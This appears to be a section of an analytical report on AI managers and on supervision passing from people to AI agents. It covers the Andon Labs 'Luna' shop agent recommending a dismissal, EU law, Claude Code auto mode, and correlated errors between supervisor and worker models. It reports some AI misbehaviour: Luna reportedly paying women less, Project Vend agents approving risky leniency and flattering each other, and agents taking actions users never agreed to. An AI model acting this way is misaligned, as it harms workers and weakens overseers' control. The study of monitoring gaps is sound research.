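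People at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the handbook but still proposed only a warning, as Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* also reports. The Andon Labs staff then pointed out that the employee had already had several formal conversations, including a written warning. Luna went through the whole history and recommended dismissal only after this second prompt. It cited the lateness, the personal purchases on the company card and the instructions the employee had ignored. It also offered a final warning with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

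Andon Labs calls this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss has fired a person, though it acknowledges that it had to remind Luna to act. "Fired" overstates Luna's role, because the staff opened the case, asked a leading question and challenged the milder answer, pushing towards dismissal in both prompts. The dismissal may well have been justified, since the worker was late 17 times in 23 shifts, but it is better evidence that an AI can write up a case for dismissal than that it can manage lateness.

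News reports differ on which model made the recommendation, probably because Andon Labs kept upgrading it. SFist (2026) says the shop opened with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and The Star says Claude Opus 4.8 was in use at the time of the dismissal. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from December, shows a screen in the shop that names Claude Fable 5.2. Over eight months, the employees' boss kept the same name while running on at least three models, each of which might have treated the same late arrival differently.

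### The same case with other models

Andon Labs replayed the dismissal case three times with each of seven models. According to TechFeed, four recommended dismissal every time, and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. In a later test, the much older GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20% of runs. Andon Labs concludes that more capable models are more likely to choose dismissal.

Three runs per model are too few to tell us much about any one model. A model that recommends dismissal 80% of the time would do so in all three runs about half the time. The differences between models are probably real, though, so whether this employee kept the job might have depended on which company's model was running the shop.

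The models were much more lenient about hiring. Luna recommended hiring a replacement whose application gave several reasons for concern, and the models agreed in all 21 replays, three for each model. When Andon Labs reminded them of the trouble with the previous employee, the models recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 runs. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring. The models also recommended hiring in 17 of the 21 replays. The applicant was turned down only because Andon Labs now required at least one successful reference check.

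A manager agent that is easy on applicants but, once prompted, hard on employees would be an unpleasant combination, because some people would lose jobs they should not have been given. A person fixed the hiring problem by writing a simple rule. A similar rule could have counted late arrivals and alerted someone at the third one, without relying on Luna's memory.

### Which powers people kept

*On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, lists the agent's access to the bank account, purchasing, the website and hiring, and describes when Luna consults its "Board". The table compares what Luna did with what Andon Labs kept for itself.

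| Matter | Luna | People at Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Interviewed applicants and made offers | Are the legal employer and guarantee pay |
| Working hours | Set the schedule and approved leave | Can overrule an illegal decision |
| Spending | Bought stock with the company card | Signed the lease and approve large purchases |
| Discipline | Wrote the rules and gave warnings | Prompted the review and questioned its first result |
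| Dismissal | Recommended it | Reviewed it and carried it out |

The company says it steps in only when Luna's decision is illegal or unethical, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Its part in the dismissal does not fit that description, because tolerating a late employee is neither illegal nor unethical. In practice, people also stepped in when they thought Luna was managing badly. That seems reasonable for an employer, but the staff should know about it, because someone who believes Luna decides will take a complaint to Luna rather than to the people who can overrule it.

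Petersson blames Luna's leniency and poor business sense for the shop's losses, which had reached $38,800 by August. Leniency towards one employee can explain only a little of that. If Luna's budget covered the rent, four months' rent would account for $30,000 of the losses.

### How workers respond to AI managers

Employees who worked under Luna called the experience "nauseating" and "disgusting", according to Ynetnews. Participants in the *Human Tool* study described the AI that led them as a partner, and one compared it to a friend. Neither account is strong evidence about workers in general, because Luna had very few staff and the study's participants spent only 15 minutes with an AI that had no power over their pay.

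Larger studies suggest that people's response depends on the kind of decision. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee had people read about workplace decisions made by either an algorithm or a human manager. Participants considered the two about equally fair for assigning and scheduling work, but for hiring and evaluating people they considered the algorithm less fair, trusted it less and felt worse about it. Many thought an algorithm could not recognise the qualities that make someone good at a job.

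Workers sometimes prefer to have an algorithm assign their tasks. Bai, Dai and colleagues ran field experiments in a warehouse for *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022). Workers who believed an algorithm had assigned their tasks considered the process fairer than those who got their tasks from a person, and they also worked faster. A plausible reason is that a human supervisor can have favourites. But warehouse tasks are short and similar, so an unlucky assignment matters little.

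These results predate AI managers that can hold a conversation, and reading about a decision is different from losing a job over it. Still, the results fit the events at Andon Market. A schedule from Luna is mostly a convenience when it works, but Lee's participants did not want an algorithm to make judgements such as whether someone is "the right fit".

An algorithm also has to be fair to earn a reputation for fairness. The business magazine Success reports that Luna set female employees' pay $2 an hour lower than a man's. The report is second-hand, and in such a small staff the gap could have an innocent cause, such as different experience. Still, such a gap would be easy to check for. According to the same article, Luna saw on camera that an employee was looking at a phone during a quiet hour, and then changed the handbook. A human manager might have done the same, but few can watch every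 hour of every shift.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human, who had little control over it, while the technology and the company behind it keep their reputations. She compares this person to the front of a car, which is designed to crumple in a crash and protect the people inside. In 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company.

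The idea usually concerns people who supervise a machine, but it applies equally to people who work under one. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs at Andon Market while Luna was offline. The Next Web reports that the employee could not take cash or cards because nobody had given the staff permission. A less patient customer might have blamed the employee, since nobody else was there. The analyst working on the client report is in the same position. If the manager agent sends the analyst last quarter's figures and the client acts on the resulting advice, the client may blame the analyst, whose name is on the interpretation.

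A complete log of actions offers some protection because it would show which file the manager sent, when it arrived, what the analyst was asked to do and whether the analyst raised a doubt. The firm could then hold responsible whoever chose the figures, or whoever decided to run the system without a check at that point. This is a good argument for keeping logs, and the Andon Market case supports it. Headlines reported that an AI had fired a worker, but the conversation records showed how much people had contributed.

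But an incomplete log can lead to unfair judgments. Luna's records contained only six of the 17 late arrivals, so anyone relying on them would have misjudged both the employee and Luna. Logs also capture less of a person's work than of an agent's, so they could omit a phone call in which the analyst warned the partner about the figures. The employer usually controls the log, so it protects the analyst only if the analyst can read the relevant part, add to it, and show it to someone other than the manager agent.

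A log also can't show what the analyst should reasonably have noticed. If the file was labelled "Q2" and the analyst had ten minutes, some people would blame the analyst and others the schedule. Recording how much time and information the manager allowed would at least let them argue about whether the analyst had enough of both.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's most specific rules on automated management are in the Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831). Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn it into national law. The directive covers people who work through digital labour platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, including those who are self-employed. A platform must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them. It may not process data about their emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while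 they are not working.

Under the directive, only a human may decide to suspend or end a worker's account or contract. Workers can ask for an explanation and a human review of important decisions, and the platform must answer a review request within two weeks. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate the effects of its automated systems and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. These rules would usually not cover an ordinary shop or consulting firm with its own employees.

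The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to hire or dismiss people, to monitor and evaluate them, or to assign tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. A manager agent that chose analysts by their past performance would probably be high-risk. Employers will have to inform workers beforehand, put competent people in charge of oversight, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A European employer therefore can't manage workload with a model that reads anger or sadness from an analyst's face or voice. The ban does not cover detecting fatigue, which the Act treats as a physical state rather than an emotion.

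Until the postponed duties apply, most employees under an AI manager in Europe have to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a computed score can count as the automated decision if the company receiving it relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an employer that approved every dismissal its AI manager recommended, without examining the cases, could be breaking the law even if a person signed each letter.

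## How delegation spreads to the supervisor's own job

Supervision can pass from people to AI systems in three ways, which are easy to confuse because each leaves people with less of it.

### Handover, expansion and onward delegation

In a handover, a person gives one of their own supervising jobs to an AI. By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve commands and file changes. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans start in "auto mode", according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In this mode, a second model blocks risky actions and allows the rest. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar option in OpenAI's Codex that passes final approval to a separate reviewer agent.

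In an expansion, an AI that already supervises gains more powers. In one test, for example, Lin and colleagues replaced AWorld's fact-checking Guard Agent with SupervisorAgent, which can rewrite what a worker reads. Other designs give the AI even more power. A manager agent assigns the work, and the AI Luna recommended a dismissal.

In onward delegation, a supervisor gives part of its own job to other agents. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes an example from Cindori, a Mac software company that Groth runs alone. Each product or area has an AI orchestrator that hands work to other agents, and a freshly started agent reviews the resulting code. Above these orchestrators, another one sends new work to the right area, follows up on stalled work, and gives Groth a summary each morning.

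The distinction matters for keeping control. A person decides on a handover and can reverse it by changing a setting. An expansion may take only one extra permission. If the supervisor is free to create agents, onward delegation can happen mid-run without anyone deciding on it.

### More workers than one person can watch

A simple argument that delegation will keep spreading rests on four premises. The number of workers grows faster than the human attention available to supervise them. A supervisor who watches only some of the work has already delegated the choice of what to see. Any supervisory task that somebody can specify can go to an agent. Nothing in the design fixes where delegation stops. If all four premises hold, people will supervise a shrinking share of the work, perhaps without anyone having chosen that.

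Groth's records illustrate the first of these. From January to early September 2026, the app Backdrop received 363 commits, which are saved sets of code changes. In two weeks from the end of September, Cindori's projects together received 5,001. Reading each one for a minute would take about six hours a day, weekends included. These counts exaggerate the growth, because Groth used to work for a day or more before saving a commit. But another app, Sensei, took in 662 finished proposals in five days, and one person can't have read those very carefully.

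The number of workers that one supervisor can oversee reliably is called the span of control, a term from management research. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, consider it crucial to establish how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They give no number, since it depends on the task, the cost of mistakes and the reliability of everyone involved. A rough upper limit is easy to calculate, though. If each worker needs r checks an hour and a check takes m minutes, one person can oversee at most

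n = 60 / (r × m)

workers. With ten two-minute checks an hour, that is three.

Better workers need fewer checks, which is a serious objection to the premise. If each worker needed one check an hour instead of ten, the same person could oversee thirty workers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that human interventions per Claude Code session among the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. But checking less often helps only if somebody knows which nine of the ten checks to skip.

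A firm could also run fewer agents. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that competition on price and speed gives agents a reason to skip expensive safety checks, and the same pressure would presumably push firms to add agents. This prediction has no data behind it, but it seems fairly safe.

### Who chooses what the supervisor sees

A supervisor who can't check everything has to choose what to check, and that choice is part of supervision. In a field experiment at Alibaba, software made most of these choices. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, in August 2024. In the second half of the month, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests, and answered the other requests themselves. The other 345 workers handled all their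 chats without the agent.

Software monitored the agent's chats and called in the worker when a request exceeded the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also take over without being called in. The table compares the agent's 11,069 chats with similar chats that people handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Chats | Duration | Customers who came back with the same issue | Rating (1 to 5) |
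|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a technical problem and a person took over | 4,879 | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged an upset customer and a person took over | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| A person took over unprompted | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| The agent finished alone | 3,874 | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Wang and colleagues report larger time savings for the agent alone (64.6%) than the table shows, because they read a logarithmic estimate directly as a percentage. The table gives the converted figures.

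Software started 81% of the takeovers, so it mostly decided which customers got a person. After a technical problem, customers who got a person were about as satisfied as those who had one throughout, while those the agent served alone gave much lower ratings. This is the best sign that the interventions helped, but it is indirect. The experiment had no group in which the agent worked without supervision, and customers rated only about one chat in six.

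The results with upset customers are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues believe that the software called workers in too late and that the workers then put in less effort. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over these chats, compared with 10.0 after a technical problem. But the software picked these chats because the customers were upset, and the comparison chats were not selected that way, so some of the low ratings would probably have occurred no matter who handled the chats. Pay may also have discouraged effort in general. Workers earned a quality bonus on the chats they handled themselves, but their pay for the agent's type of chat depended only on volume.

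The experiment also showed a benefit outside the supervised chats. Ratings for requests that only people handled rose by 0.09 points, and workers switched away from those conversations less often. Across all chats, service was about 3% faster, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts.

People still partly choose what they see, because a person decided when the software should raise an alarm. But whoever writes such a rule does so without seeing the cases it will apply to. Alibaba's software typically noticed upset customers late in the conversation, while workers who took over unprompted did so earlier. People can therefore keep part of the choice if they have time to check chats without waiting for an alarm. Workers in the experiment had about three chats open at once, and it is hard to imagine them doing this with thirty.

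### Approval as a task for a model

Supervisors may delegate even the approval of an agent's actions to a model, because people do this badly when they have to do it all day. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

It also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks, and once in each session replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the model used in auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' blocking rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

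Keeping the person as a second check would have added very little. Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the model let through. This probably understates what an engineer guarding a live database would catch, because the testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing to lose, and Anthropic sells the product. But the engineer would have to do far better to close the gap.

An agent may not do a task well even if somebody can specify it, because the specification may leave out what matters. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the checking model missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that the developers examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change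 hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Stakeholders often don't think about such questions until they come up, so nobody can write down the answers beforehand.

People still make most of the larger decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. They also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, and are much less critical of single commands. The case that delegation spreads to the supervisor's own job is therefore strong for routine checks and weaker for goals, although the agent was already making about 30% of the planning decisions.

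People can hand over approval and still keep watching. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed ("on the loop"). The interruptions show that someone was watching at those moments, but not that people caught the dangerous actions, since the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections.

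### Whether anything stops the process

Some limits on delegation already exist. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the overhead of delegating a simple task can exceed the value of the work. On digital labour platforms, EU law requires a human to make the final decision on ending a worker's contract.

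But people can move all of these, and some are already moving. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run some shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Two months later, auto mode became the default in Claude Code, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

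An orchestrator can take over more of the supervisor's job when it runs on a better model, even if nobody changes the design. Groth ran the first orchestrators in Codex for about a month and often had to step into the individual agents' conversations. After moving the same set-up to Claude Opus 5.5, Groth found that the orchestrator followed up with the agents by itself, a role the design had left open.

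The argument therefore supports a tendency for delegation to spread, but it doesn't prove that people will end up supervising nothing, because costs, laws and bad experiences can all halt a handover. Still, a limit exists only where somebody sets and maintains it.

### An AI chief executive over an AI shopkeeper

An early attempt to have one business agent supervise another shows what can go wrong. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly by giving discounts to anyone who asked. For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave it an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently.

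Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash, the chief executive, approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. The business started to make money, though Anthropic suspects this happened despite Cash. Better tools seem to have helped more, along with a fixed procedure that required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The changes overlapped, so nobody can say how much each one contributed.

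The requests Cash approved are stronger evidence of poor supervision than its approval rate of eight in nine, since people approve a larger share of Claude Code's requests. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Cash and Claudius were both ready to go ahead when another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The two agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic writes that they had many of the same deficiencies and blind spots. Some nights they exchanged messages for hours, drifting into talk of "eternal transcendence".

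Tomašev and colleagues discuss a related problem, the authority gradient. The term comes from aviation, where a large gap in rank or experience can keep a junior crew member from speaking up about a mistake. An AI agent that tends to agree with whoever instructs it may also fail to challenge a supervisor. Claudius, for example, answered one of Cash's grandest announcements with even more extravagant praise. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when a request breaks no rule but is ambiguous in context, agents should question it or ask for a person. This would have helped in the onion case only if one of the agents had found the contract suspicious.

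People in this shop kept one important power, control over purchases. Claudius had no access to a payment system, so it had to ask a human before buying anything.

### When supervisor and worker make the same mistake

A supervisor adds little if it is wrong in the same cases as the worker. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

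FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

FA stands for false agreement, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the data agent and its supervisor each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent (ρ = 0), 1% of false claims get past both. If the correlation is 0.36, 4.2% do, about four times as many.

People who want an independent check often choose a supervisor from another developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

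The formula shows why the change made so little difference. In the example, lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 4.2% to 3.3%, while keeping the old correlation but halving the supervisor's error rate reduces it to 2.9%. A more accurate supervisor from the same family can therefore be the better choice. However, the models in this study judged the same fixed claims, and a supervisor that reads a worker's own persuasive answer might agree with it more often.

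Improving the models may not solve the problem either. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are more alike, so one model is less likely to notice another's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture, and also when they are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as capability rises.

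Adding more AI reviewers may provide little extra protection because they can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models provides only about two votes' worth of independent information.

Designers can gain some independence by changing what the supervisor reads. Claude Code's checking model is also a Claude model, but it sees only the user's messages and the proposed actions. The software removes the worker's explanations and tool results before the check, so the worker can't use them to influence the decision. In Anthropic's tests, putting them back made the checker worse at catching actions that went too far. Similarly, a supervisor checking the client report is more likely to notice the wrong quarter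 if it compares the draft directly with the database than if it first reads the data agent's account of its work.

### Who answers for a chain of agents

Suppose the partner gives the client report to a manager agent, which gives the figures to the data agent, which asks a search agent for one missing number. The partner can't realistically check the search agent and may not know that it exists. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent should check the one directly below it and send a signed report upwards. The manager agent would judge how well the data agent checks the search agent's work. Each agent would remain responsible for all the work it had accepted, including the parts it passed on.

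The signature would show who vouched for the number, which is useful after a failure, but it wouldn't make the number right. If each report is accurate 95% of the time and errors are independent, all three reports in a chain are accurate only about 86% of the time.

Delegation can also make it unclear who authorised a task. Inside a Claude Code sub-agent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task the user never requested looks authorised. Claude Code therefore runs a check when the main agent hands out work, while it is still clear that an agent chose the task. A second check when the work comes back can add a warning but doesn't discard the results.

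DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that even a complete record does not make an AI bear the consequences of its decisions. Human operators know that a reckless decision could end their careers, but an AI has no career to lose, so the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. When nobody supervises the top supervisor, those people bear the consequences of decisions they neither made nor saw. DeBardeleben concludes that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. This is an old and sound accounting principle, though the evidence on shared errors suggests that two copies of one model barely satisfy it.

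For long delegation chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks". At certain points, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. An agent has no money or legal standing, so only a company behind it can accept liability. Inside a single firm, therefore, only stopping to ask changes anything.

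### Limits on delegation and what they cost

Designers have several ways to keep supervision from spreading without limit. Few of them have evidence behind them.

| Limit | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reserved to named people | Waiting time, and attention that fades with repetition | Poor results for routine approvals, no trial of a short list of major decisions |
| Fixed code at the top | Someone must write and update rules that apply literally | Good results on single tool calls, no test above a hierarchy of AI supervisors |
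| A cap on delegation depth | More work and reading for each agent, more questions for people | No published test found |
| Different models for supervisor and worker | A second supplier, and possibly a less accurate supervisor | Errors less correlated, but little change in how many slip past both |
| Sampled human audits | Staff time, and harm that people discover only afterwards | No published test found for teams of agents |

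Reserving decisions for people is likely to work best when the list is short. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they think harder about a few large questions, although plans may also contain more to disagree with. For the client report, the partner might keep the decisions to change the goal, send the document, and give any agent new powers. The last is the easiest to forget, and it is the one that keeps delegation from spreading. The partner also needs time and access to the files, because without them reserving a decision only determines who is blamed for it.

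Code at the top can enforce a rule that Tomašev and colleagues call privilege attenuation. An agent that delegates a task can pass on only the permissions the task requires. If the data agent can read only one client's figures, the search agent below it can't read another client's. The code doesn't need to understand the work, but somebody has to define the permissions narrowly enough, and permissions that are too narrow will stop legitimate work.

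A depth cap is just as easy to enforce, since a contract can count how many times a task has changed hands. The drawback depends on what the extra levels do. If Groth removed the top orchestrator, Groth would have to go back to routing tasks and chasing stalled ones, and Groth is already the bottleneck. A depth cap also doesn't limit width, so a supervisor could still have two hundred workers directly below it. A firm would need to limit both, and research gives little guidance on either limit.

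Using different models has been tested most directly, and it seems less effective than its reputation suggests. It still makes sense when the second model is at least as accurate as the first. Gorbett and colleagues also offer an inexpensive way to look for shared errors without knowing the right answers. The software asks both models about two opposite claims, such as "the third quarter's sales exceeded 4 million" and "the third quarter's sales did not exceed 4 million". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. But the test misses a shared error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

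Audits can find such mistakes because a person compares the work with the source, but they need large samples. If 2% of reports contain a serious error, an auditor has to draw about 149 at random for a 95% chance of including at least one faulty report. A firm with forty clients produces 160 quarterly reports a year, so it would have to check nearly all of them, while a service like Taobao's handles that many chats in minutes. If auditors recognise only half the errors they see, they need to check about twice as many reports. Ordinary code outside the supervisor's control should pick the sample, because a supervisor that picked it would again be choosing what people see.
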